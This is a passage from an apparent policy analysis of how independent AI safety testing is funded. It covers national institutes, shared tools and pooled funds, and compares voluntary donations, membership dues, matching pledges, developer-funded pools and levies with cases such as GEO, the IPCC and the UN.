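Congress has not settled how much CAISI will receive. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously backed a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre through 2032, but Congress would still have to vote the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. By mid-November lawmakers still had not passed the science budgets for the fiscal year that had begun on 1 October, and they faced a deadline of 11 December (McKenzie,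 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Tax funding protects a testing body from free riding by other countries but leaves it dependent on a single legislature.

American public money also pays for AI testing outside CAISI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes another NIST scheme, which grades models on data that only the scheme provides. New York State is launching a testing centre at Binghamton University, and Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) relays a complaint that the federal government has failed to act. If New York is paying because the federal government won't, one public payer is replacing another, which hardly happened at GEO. But New York has its own AI law to enforce and might have wanted a testing centre anyway.

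### A network of institutes

Ten of the public testing bodies belong to an international network, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members. In December 2025, the members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a change of focus towards measurement and announces that the UK will be the network's coordinator.

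Like GEO's members, the network's members keep their own staff and equipment and agree on common methods. GEO also has a fund and an office for coordination. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British institute's account of a meeting in Seoul that July, describes work by individual members and mentions no common budget or secretariat. Britain's offer to coordinate is a contribution in kind, much like lending staff to GEO.

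The members have run joint tests while keeping separate budgets. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first in late 2024, on a Llama model from Meta that anyone could download. In a second exercise, nine members tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Farsi, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The third, in 2025, tested agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) for leaks of private information, fraud and hacking.

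The language tests suited this way of paying. Kenya had its own reason to test in Kiswahili and could find people to judge the answers more easily than Japan could. A test in Japanese would not have replaced Kenya's if Kenya had dropped out, so Kenya could not save money by relying on its partners. The institutes also avoided the problem of access by choosing models they could run on their own computers. Neither advantage would help much with testing an unreleased model for biological weapons knowledge. Several governments want to run much the same test of that kind, and few want to discuss it with the others.

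Common standards have been slower to develop. The network finished its first guide to good practice in July 2026, twenty months after it began. The guide builds on an American draft and covers how to choose benchmarks, get the best performance out of a model and keep results comparable. Members have also published shorter pieces on open questions. One, from France's institute, covers what evaluators should do first when they are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. It advises them to start with tests that need few resources and go further only if the results might change somebody's decision.

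This work is useful and adds little cost, since each institute needed good methods anyway. But the arrangement also makes the network vulnerable to its members' other aims. NIST (2026) says CAISI will use the discussions to advocate for American interests as well as good measurement. A government that sends staff for that reason may withdraw them if the common method starts to favour a competitor.

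Funding that members announce together may also depend on national politics. At the network's first meeting, in San Francisco, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on risks from AI-generated content. They paid through separate national bodies. The American part was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the US government dismantled in 2025.

### Who looks after Inspect and Moonshot

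The British institute maintains Inspect with Meridian Labs, which makes open-source tools for AI evaluation. The institute also worked with Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute on a companion library of ready-made tests. METR has moved from its own testing software to Inspect, so it now benefits from engineering that British taxpayers pay for.

Singapore has a similar arrangement for Project Moonshot. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the country's media and communications regulator set up in 2023, maintains the software. Its members include Google, IBM and Microsoft, which gain a say in how customers and regulators will test their products.

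Inspect needs continual maintenance because developers change how outside programs connect to their models, and new kinds of test need new features. Even so, ten engineers working on it at £150,000 each would cost only £1.5 million a year, about 2 per cent of the institute's £66 million. Britain would probably pay that for its own tests even if nobody else used the software.

Inspect is safer than GEO's data infrastructure because its main funder is also one of its heaviest users. GEO's infrastructure had no such funder, because each agency could already read its own data without it.

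If Britain lost interest, METR, developers and other institutes would have reasons to continue work on the existing code, but each might wait for another to volunteer.

### Money in a common pot

The largest pooled fund in the table, the Alignment Project, pays mainly for research, not testing. The British institute leads it, and it gives grants for work on making AI systems act as people intend. Greenberg's *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* reports that it started in 2025 with £15 million and backing from Anthropic, Amazon and Canada's institute. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI had promised £5.6 million of that, nearly half the increase, and Microsoft had also joined. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*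 (2026) counts 60 projects in eight countries.

The fund nearly doubled in under a year, so it doesn't look much like GEO's. OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the total, so the project could survive losing OpenAI more easily than GEO survived losing American money. The grants also appeal to the companies in ways that bookkeeping and repairing old benchmarks don't. The research may improve the donors' own products, and each donor can point to projects it helped pay for.

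The AI Safety Fund is closer to GEO's Trust Fund. Four of the richest AI developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, started it with several philanthropists in October 2023, through the Frontier Model Forum, to support independent research on testing advanced models. It began with a little over $10 million. Spread over three years, that is less than $4 million a year, while GEO's donors paid about $5 million in 2024.

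These companies can afford more, as developers' payments to Arena suggest. Developers also contribute in kind. The British package in October included up to £200 million in credits for a new biosecurity laboratory to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Credits cost a company less than their face value if it has spare computing capacity, and the laboratory can't use them to pay biologists.

Charitable donors fill part of the gap. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, put about $25 million into benchmarks for AI agents. METR received $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings together wealthy donors. METR has chosen not to take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. This keeps its funding independent of those companies but makes it rely on a small number of people who care about AI risk.

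Demand for such evaluators is growing. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside testers, amid doubts about the testers' independence and the state of the science. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks all the leading developers to let evaluators work inside their companies. It bars evaluators from taking payment that depends on their findings or doing other significant business with the developers. These conditions limit who can pay for the work as it expands. The payment rule appears to allow a flat fee, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back may still feel pressure.

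### Why hard tests keep getting more expensive

A satellite can measure forests for a decade, but a benchmark becomes less useful as models learn to answer its questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* models this decline. Testers learn most from a question when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do. If every model gets a question right, or every model gets it wrong, testers can't use it to compare them.

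A benchmark score becomes a poor guide to which model is better when few of the questions still separate the models. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions near the limit of current ability, and one model can answer 70 per cent of such questions while another can answer 60 per cent. The better model will come out ahead about 93 per cent of the time. If models improve until only ten of the 100 questions still separate them, and the gap on those ten is the same, the better model will come out ahead only about two thirds of the time, splitting ties evenly.

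*The Benchmark Ceiling* cites SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models passed the human level within eighteen months of its release. A payer therefore has to keep buying harder questions. The paper argues that their cost rises faster and faster, because fewer people can write them. A question writer has to know a field deeply, understand how AI models fail, and defend answers that other experts may dispute.

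The evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than a thousand people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, the platform paid them 15 to 25 per cent more per hour than they reported earning in their main jobs. This premium was 35 to 50 per cent for people with the scarcest credentials and hardest tasks, and almost zero for those doing routine tasks. After allowing for field, credentials and experience, the paper finds that the premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter.

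Freelancers usually get no pension or paid holidays, so some of the average premium may make up for that rather than reflect scarcity. The 28-point difference is better evidence of scarcity, since everyone on the platform works on similar terms. But many of these people were doing AI training tasks, not writing benchmarks, and the data do not show the price of hard questions rising over time. The data also come from a company that sells expert labour and would gain if buyers believed it was scarce.

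If an expert spent 20 hours on each question at $150 an hour, a benchmark with 500 questions would cost $1.5 million in wages. A large developer could easily afford that, but the same sum is 15 per cent of the $10 million that Congress gave CAISI. CAISI would have to pay it for every subject it wanted to cover, and again the next year if the questions lasted only a year. A shortage of experts to write the questions could be a worse problem, because a higher budget might only move the same few people from one benchmark to another.

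The argument also assumes that people will keep writing the hardest questions, but many useful tests don't depend on that. An agent can try to break into a simulated network, and a computer can check a mathematical proof without an expert who already knows the answer. Models can also help write questions for other models. These methods could slow the rise in cost, though someone still has to decide whether a test measures a danger that matters.

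*The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes that publicly funded institutes like NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory produce hard benchmarks, recruiting and paying experts to write them. One reason to use public money is that businesses now waste effort by paying separately to check AI systems before relying on them. Each keeps what it learns to itself, so the next has to start again.

That is a good argument for some public money, but not for any particular amount. Setting the amount would require knowing, among other things, what another hard question is worth to society and what share of that value its producer can capture. The paper lists both as open questions. Governments are also not always independent. NIST is one of the institutions the paper uses as a model, and its AI centre has the task of promoting American AI. A buyer in Brazil might trust the centre to test a Chinese model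 for software faults and still doubt its overall ranking of Chinese and American products.

### Signs of free riding

Most of this money comes from taxes, but countries' contributions to shared testing are still voluntary. Although British taxpayers must help pay for Inspect, no treaty obliges Britain to maintain it for METR or Kenya. The argument from GEO therefore applies to whatever the institutes give away, but not to the taxes that fund them.

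A low total is again the hardest sign to establish. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs five times what his own bill offers, and IFP thinks it cannot do its job on $15 million. Both want a bigger centre, so their opinions have the same weakness as GEO delegates' ambitious plans. Epoch's search for a FrontierMath sponsor is stronger evidence. It ended with a developer whose models the benchmark would test, which suggests that independent money was short, at least for one costly test in 2024.

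Shared AI testing has few payers compared with the number of countries that use AI. The network has ten members, one of which is the EU, representing 27 countries. A handful of companies and foundations supply most of the money in the shared funds. Many other governments have citizens who benefit from the tests. Some of these governments are poor, and some may not know what they would be paying for, so not all of them are deliberately free riding. GEO looks similar, with 14 of its 117 members paying.

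The clearest sign is dependence on one payer, Britain. If Britain cut its institute by 86 per cent, the loss would be about $76 million a year, more than all the other public payers in the table spend together, even on generous assumptions. Nobody knows how much of that loss the other payers would replace. At GEO, the other payers replaced about 28 per cent in the first year. The United States, Japan or the EU could replace much more if they wanted similar tests for themselves, but they might not take over the parts that Britain gives away.

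GEO is a poor guide to how likely such a cut is, because its secretariat did work that no donor needed for itself. A government could stop paying without losing its satellites, but if Britain closed the AI Security Institute, it would lose its own early warning about models that could help someone attack its hospitals and power stations. The American budget request is the best evidence that this difference matters.

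The rapid growth in funding for AI testing also counts against the comparison. GEO spent twenty years on a small, fairly stable budget, while the institute Britain has built since 2023 has a far larger budget that keeps growing. New York and Australia are setting up their own testers, and developers have begun to pay into the Alignment Project. But GEO might also have looked healthy three years after its founding, when governments were still keen. Growth would refute a forecast of chronic shortage only if it kept pace with the need for testing, which, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling*, grows with every new model.

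National spending helps other countries only as far as they can use the results. In the example of the four states' weather stations, the archive could reach its best level without donations only because every state published all its readings. A government that publishes its testing software but not its findings about hacking shares only part of what it pays for.

Budgets do not show how large that part is. To estimate it, the institutes would have to separate what they spend on software, methods and published results from what they spend on confidential advice to ministers. Developers would have to do the same for their own safety testing, which may well cost more than everything in the table. Without those figures, it is unclear whether the £66 million mainly benefits AI users worldwide or mainly pays for a national security programme that also releases some free software.

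## Ways of paying other than voluntary donations

Nothing obliges Britain to keep paying for AI tests that other countries use. A treaty could, but compulsory payments would help a fund that relies on donations only if its problems arose because giving was voluntary. GEO lost most of its American funding while the United States was reviewing its support for international bodies in general. A government that is reconsidering such support may be as willing to withhold compulsory payments as voluntary ones.

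### Membership fees

In March 2025 China proposed that GEO switch from donations to membership fees. GEO recorded the idea alongside other ways of raising money, such as a large company-sponsored exhibition, and members recognised that any option involving public funds would take time. China argued for compulsory payment again that September, but GEO still relies on donations.

A fee could follow the United Nations' scale, which sets dues mainly by national income. China's rate on that scale is about 20 per cent, so it would have owed about 0.93 million of the 4.64 million francs in GEO's 2024 budget. The poorest members would have owed 46 francs each, less than it would cost to collect. Most of the new money would have to come from the richer countries that now give nothing.

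GEO would also have trouble enforcing a fee, because its data are open to everyone. A member that didn't pay could lose its vote or its chance of a committee seat, but it would still have the data. EUMETSAT, which runs Europe's weather satellites and spends several hundred million euros a year, is better placed to enforce payment. Its 30 member states pay in proportion to national income, and their forecasters need the satellites every day. It has also charged outsiders for some of its most timely data.

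Dues increase the number of payers. In recent years about 150 of the UN's 193 members have paid their regular dues in full, whereas 14 of GEO's 117 members paid anything in 2024. China's payments for climate work show the same effect within one country. ThePrint reports that China agreed to cover 20 per cent of the core budget of the UN climate convention for 2026 and 2027, which comes to about €8 million a year. In 2024 it gave 17,940 francs to the voluntary fund of the UN's climate science panel, or 0.3 per cent of the total. China also helps the panel in ways that the fund's accounts leave out, but the difference is still very large.

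Dues work less well when a large member decides not to pay. A state that owes the UN two years of dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but this has not stopped the United States from running up large debts. Early in 2026 the UN's secretary-general warned of "imminent financial collapse" unless members paid or changed the organisation's financial rules. Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes* names the United States as the main debtor. In 1961, when Olson and Zeckhauser compared payment records, larger members had tended to pay more of what they owed.

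Losing a vote sometimes matters to a government. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, in 2011, lost its vote there in 2013 and left in 2018. It rejoined in 2023, partly because American officials worried that China was gaining influence over the agency's work on AI. It then announced it would leave again at the end of 2026. Over those fifteen years, the United States paid its compulsory UNESCO dues less reliably than it donated to GEO.

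Private donors can replace some of the missing public money. In January 2025, Michael Bloomberg promised to help cover what the United States would not pay to the climate convention. UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) shows that the convention's voluntary fund received $37.0 million in the first eight months of 2026. Bloomberg's foundation gave $12.05 million of that, and the American government gave nothing. However, the fund now depends on one foundation for about a third of its income.

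For AI testing, dues would best suit small common costs that no national institute needs to cover on its own, such as a secretariat for the international network or a shared format for incident reports. Ten members could easily split a $5 million bill. The tests themselves cost far more, and a country would probably refuse to have a treaty set what it spends on testing for its own security.

### Suggested shares and pledging rounds

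The UN Environment Programme suggests a fair share for each country to contribute to its main fund, but can't make any country pay. When it introduced these suggested shares in 2003, the number of countries paying rose from roughly 75 a year to more than a hundred. A suggested share gives officials a definite amount to request from their finance ministries, and GEO's members have no such figure. But the effect faded, and by 2022 fewer than half of the UN's members were paying.

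The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, asks donors for four years of money at a time. Donors negotiate the total and the spending plan together, so each can see what the others offer before it commits. The staff also don't have to ask for money every year, and a government that has publicly announced a four-year pledge can't drop it without others noticing.

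A funding round can still fall short. Climate Home News' *GEF raises $3.9bn ahead of funding deadline, $1bn below previous budget* (2026) describes a shortfall that will last for years unless late pledges fill it. Under annual giving, a new government could make up for a bad year sooner.

The negotiation also gives donors influence over spending. After the 2026 round, Niels Annen, Germany's state secretary for development, said the new guidelines reflected the country's priorities very well. That influence is harmless if Germany wants more forests planted, but in AI testing a similar bargain could let the main donors decide which dangers testers look for and which companies they examine. A fund could reduce this risk by negotiating the amount of money with donors and leaving the choice of tests to scientists the donors can't dismiss.

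### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A large donor can offer to match what others give. If the large state in the four-state example refuses to pay for the archive alone but adds two dollars to every dollar from the small states, each dollar from a small state buys three dollars' worth of archive. The small states then keep paying until 1/√G falls to a third, at G = 9. Together they pay 3 and the large state pays 6. The large state nets 6, and each small state nets 5 if they split their 3 equally. All four states netted 4 each when the large state paid for everything.

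The offer works only if the small states believe that the large one will pay nothing without them. If they expect it to give in and pay its usual 4, none will want to go first. One that did would net at most 3, compared with the 4 it gets by waiting. A law can make the refusal more believable. American law, for example, limits the United States to a third of all contributions to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, so American officials can't easily make up for what others fail to give.

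Britain could make such an offer for AI tests, but the threat behind it would be believable only for tests Britain doesn't need. Other countries know that Britain needs testing software, so they can expect it to maintain Inspect whatever they do. They have less reason to expect Britain to pay for a test in Farsi.

Threshold pledges take effect only if the total reaches a set amount. Bob and Sally, who had no radio station because neither would pay the full 150, could each promise to pay 75 if the other does too. Neither could then get the station by waiting for the other to buy it.

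A new benchmark could begin in the same way. If it cost $1.5 million, ten users could each pledge $150,000 and agree that all the pledges would lapse if one was missing. But if only nine users pledged, the organisers would be tempted to write a slightly shorter benchmark rather than cancel it, and users who foresaw this would each hope to be the one who didn't pay. The method is also less suitable for maintaining an existing benchmark, because cancelling it over one missing payment would waste the money already spent on it.

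The Global Environment Facility has used a milder condition, which let donors withhold part of their own money if a large donor fell behind on its pledge. Some did so when the United States was in arrears. The rule gave the United States a reason to pay, but it also meant that the Facility received less from other donors while the United States was behind.

### Paying for what is missing

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and two other UN bodies set up the Systematic Observations Financing Facility in 2021 to pay for weather readings that poor countries can't afford to make. WMO rules call for a station at least every 200 kilometres on land, reporting every hour. Many of the least developed countries fall far short of this. The facility gives them grants to build or repair stations and then helps with the running costs as long as the readings reach the rest of the world.

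This addresses gaps that open data leaves, such as the missing rain gauges in Uganda. Rich countries benefit too, because global forecasting models need readings from everywhere. In 2021 the World Bank, the WMO and Britain's Met Office estimated that meeting the standard worldwide would bring more than $5 billion a year in benefits.

Even so, by the end of 2024 the facility had raised only roughly half of the $200 million it sought for its first three years. It was well designed, with a clear purpose and a high estimated return, but it still depended on donors who would each benefit if someone else paid.

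Its payment rule would suit AI testing well. A similar fund could pay a university in Malawi to write a safety test in Chichewa, and then pay it each year to replace leaked questions and publish the results. The fund would need much less money than one for weather stations, because a test needs skilled people but no towers or balloons. It would also attract donors who like to point to something they made possible, as Norway did with GEO's atlas of ecosystems.

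### The climate panel and two American cuts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, is a good comparison for GEO because it also relies on voluntary contributions, has a similar income and is hosted by the WMO. Hundreds of scientists write its reports without pay, and the contributions mainly pay for people from poorer countries to attend meetings. In 2024, 26 of its 195 member countries contributed, along with the European Union and two UN bodies (IPCC, 2025).

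The United States stopped paying the panel in 2017, resumed at a lower level the next year, and stopped again in 2025. The other contributors reacted very differently the second time.

| Millions of Swiss francs | American money lost | Change in all other contributions | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2017 | 1.96 | +2.20 | All of it |
| GEO, 2025 | 1.66 | +0.46 | 28 per cent |
| IPCC, 2025 (preliminary) | 1.45 | about 0 | None |

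In 2016 the United States supplied 45 per cent of the panel's income, an even larger share than it later supplied at GEO. Yet the panel's total income rose in 2017, from 4.38 million francs to 4.62 million. Norway's contribution grew from 58,000 francs to 455,000, and Sweden's from 80,000 to 393,000. The accounts slightly overstate the recovery, because they include some money that governments promised in 2017 but paid in the next two years. Without that money, other contributors replaced roughly two thirds of the lost US funding, still more than twice the share replaced at GEO.

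Promises to give more were a poor guide to what governments paid. Climate Home's *EU and others to fill UN climate science funding gap* listed Australia and Japan among the governments willing to give more in 2017. Japan gave the same amount as the year before, and Australia gave less.

The 2017 response shows that a voluntary fund can survive losing its largest donor, so GEO's shortage was not inevitable. The response also doesn't fit the theory well, since countries that cared only about the total would have replaced just part of the loss. Some governments probably wanted to be seen defending climate science after the United States had rejected it.

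By 2025 that motive was weaker or had to compete with other demands. The United States was cutting support for many international bodies at once, so other governments had many gaps to fill. The panel also had much larger reserves. In 2017 it expected them to run out by the end of the year, but at the start of 2025 it held 17.8 million francs, more than two years' spending. A finance ministry could reasonably decide that other bodies needed help sooner. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports an estimate that five or six countries could fill the gap for less than half a million dollars each. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that this has not happened.

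If large reserves explain the weak response, donations should recover as the reserves shrink. IPCC (2026) projects that the reserves will last until the end of 2028 if contributions stay at the 2025 level of 3.8 million francs and spending follows present plans. By mid-2026 the panel had received 19 per cent of that year's approved budget, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. But governments often pay late in the year, and less than a third of the 2025 contributions had arrived by the end of June 2025.

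The American cut explains only part of the shortage. Contributions had already fallen from 8.8 million francs in 2023 to 5.3 million in 2024, while the United States was still paying. Nearly nine tenths of that fall came from the European Union, whose recorded contribution dropped from 3.1 million francs to 40,000. A voluntary fund can run short when any large donor pays unevenly from year to year.

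As at GEO, the size of the panel's shortage depends on its spending plan. To cover its planned spending from 2026 to 2029, the panel would need contributions to average 116 per cent more than in 2025. If it moved all meetings online from 2027 and stopped translating and printing its new reports, it would need only 14 per cent more. But those cuts would mostly hurt poorer countries. Before an online meeting in December 2026, more than 30 African governments warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief (*Q&A*, 2026) that fewer than ten African countries had been able to take part.

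The panel's secretariat had called that meeting after members failed in October to agree on a 2027 budget. Without a budget, the secretariat would have lost permission to spend the money it already had. Basu (2026) explains in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that many rich countries, small islands and the poorest countries wanted the next main reports by 2028, in time for a review of the Paris climate agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya wanted more time. On 4 December the members approved a budget for 2027 and put off the argument about dates.

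Compulsory dues would not have prevented this dispute. An AI testing fund with the same rule could have enough money and still have to stop work because one government disliked a test of its country's models. To avoid this, the fund would need to either continue last year's budget until members agree on a new one or approve budgets by majority vote.

### A fund that AI developers pay into

Developers could pay for shared testing themselves. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading companies each contribute to a fund 0.05 per cent of what they invest in general-purpose AI, including data centres and chips. It estimates this at $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels, about what a large American company pays its auditors. A separate non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.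 Five companies paying $30 million each would provide $150 million a year, more than Britain spends on its institute.

The main attraction is independence, because a company that hires its own assessor can hire a more lenient one next year. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some of the factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

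The economists changed several things at once, so the central pool may not be the main reason for the improvement. The inspectors could also measure the same chimney again, while an AI assessor needs the developer's permission each time it examines an unreleased model. A central fund can stop a company from choosing its assessor, but it can't make the company give the assessor access.

Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany's technical inspection associations, now known as TÜV. More than 20 business owners formed the first one after a boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865. They had a strong reason to pay, because a faulty boiler could destroy their own factories. An AI developer bears much less of the harm if its model helps a stranger attack a hospital. Koivula and Tlaie therefore propose that insurers charge less to companies that pass an assessment, and that the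 law make developers liable for harm. Until that happens, the fund would depend on goodwill, and each developer would gain from a rival's payment.

A formula that charges companies based on their own investment would fall more heavily on Google or Microsoft than on Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of their computing from other companies. A charge based on the cost of training models, including rented computing, would be fairer but harder to check.

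Antitrust law is a further worry because the companies paying for the tests compete with one another. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator and a role for civil society would help. American law is fairly lenient toward joint research and testing, and ventures that register with the government face ordinary damages instead of triple damages if they lose a lawsuit. An agreement to pay for tests therefore carries much less legal risk than an agreement to withhold any model that fails them, which a court could see as competitors limiting supply. But a fund may do little for safety if the test results never delay a release.

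### Levies and compulsory audits

If a law sets the charge, companies don't need to agree with one another, and none can free ride by refusing to pay. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration to review their products, and the fee for a full application is now more than $4 million. They accepted the fees largely because the agency used the money to hire reviewers and reach decisions sooner. The agency renegotiates the scheme with the industry every five years, and critics argue that this makes it too eager to please the companies it regulates.

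AI developers would have less to gain from such a fee, because in most places they can sell a model without anyone's approval. If they needed approval to sell, they would have a reason to want plenty of testers. Without a licensing requirement, the fee would be a tax, and companies would fight it as one. The fee need not be large, however. A levy of 0.1 per cent on $50 billion of sales would raise $50 million, nearly twice what the American government has requested for CAISI in 2027.

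The European Union charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide profit. A platform that makes no profit pays nothing, so a similar levy on AI could miss a fast-growing developer that was losing money. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 a European court ruled in their favour because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set its method for calculating the fee. The court gave the Commission up to a year to correct the mistake. A testing body that relied on a new levy would need reserves to survive similar lawsuits.

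When the law requires audits, each company pays for its own. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The audits begin in 2028. Governments don't have to fund them, and one developer can't rely on another's audit.

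But letting a company pick its own auditor brings back the incentives that the Gujarat experiment removed. Koivula and Tlaie point to the American energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and made those companies fund it through a compulsory fee. Companies still choose their auditors, but the auditors now have to worry about what the board will find. An AI audit law could copy this arrangement, or require companies to accept an auditor assigned by a central fund.

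Paying for audits also doesn't fund shared tools. Ten auditors might each write a private set of questions, making their results hard for customers to compare. Regulators could partly solve this by requiring every audit to include a common benchmark, whose owner could then charge auditors to use it. Even then, METR's policy of refusing developers' money would keep it from taking on paid audits, and new audit firms would have to compete with developers for the few specialists available.

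### Relocation and poorer countries

A levy on developers based in a country gives them a reason to move, but a levy on sales there doesn't, because a company that moves abroad still has to pay it. None of the leading developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so the state depends on them wanting to do business there. The greater risk with a sales levy is that a company stops selling. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the European Union, citing uncertainty about its rules. Europe could manage without them for a while, but a small country that tried to charge developers might lose access to the product.

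Charging foreign companies also changes a government's incentives, because the government gets tests at the developer's expense instead of paying into a common fund whose benefits mostly go to others. The world could therefore end up with many overlapping audits and levies. Developers would then have good reason to support a single audit that several governments accept, and those governments could ask in return that its results be public.

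Poorer countries would do better under a levy on developers than under membership fees, since they would owe nothing and could read whatever the testers published. But they would have little say over which tests were funded, because lawmakers in Illinois or Brussels will naturally put local users first. Reserving 5 per cent of a fund of $150 million a year would provide $7.5 million for tests in languages and conditions that the paying governments had no reason to examine, and people from the poorer countries could decide how to spend it.
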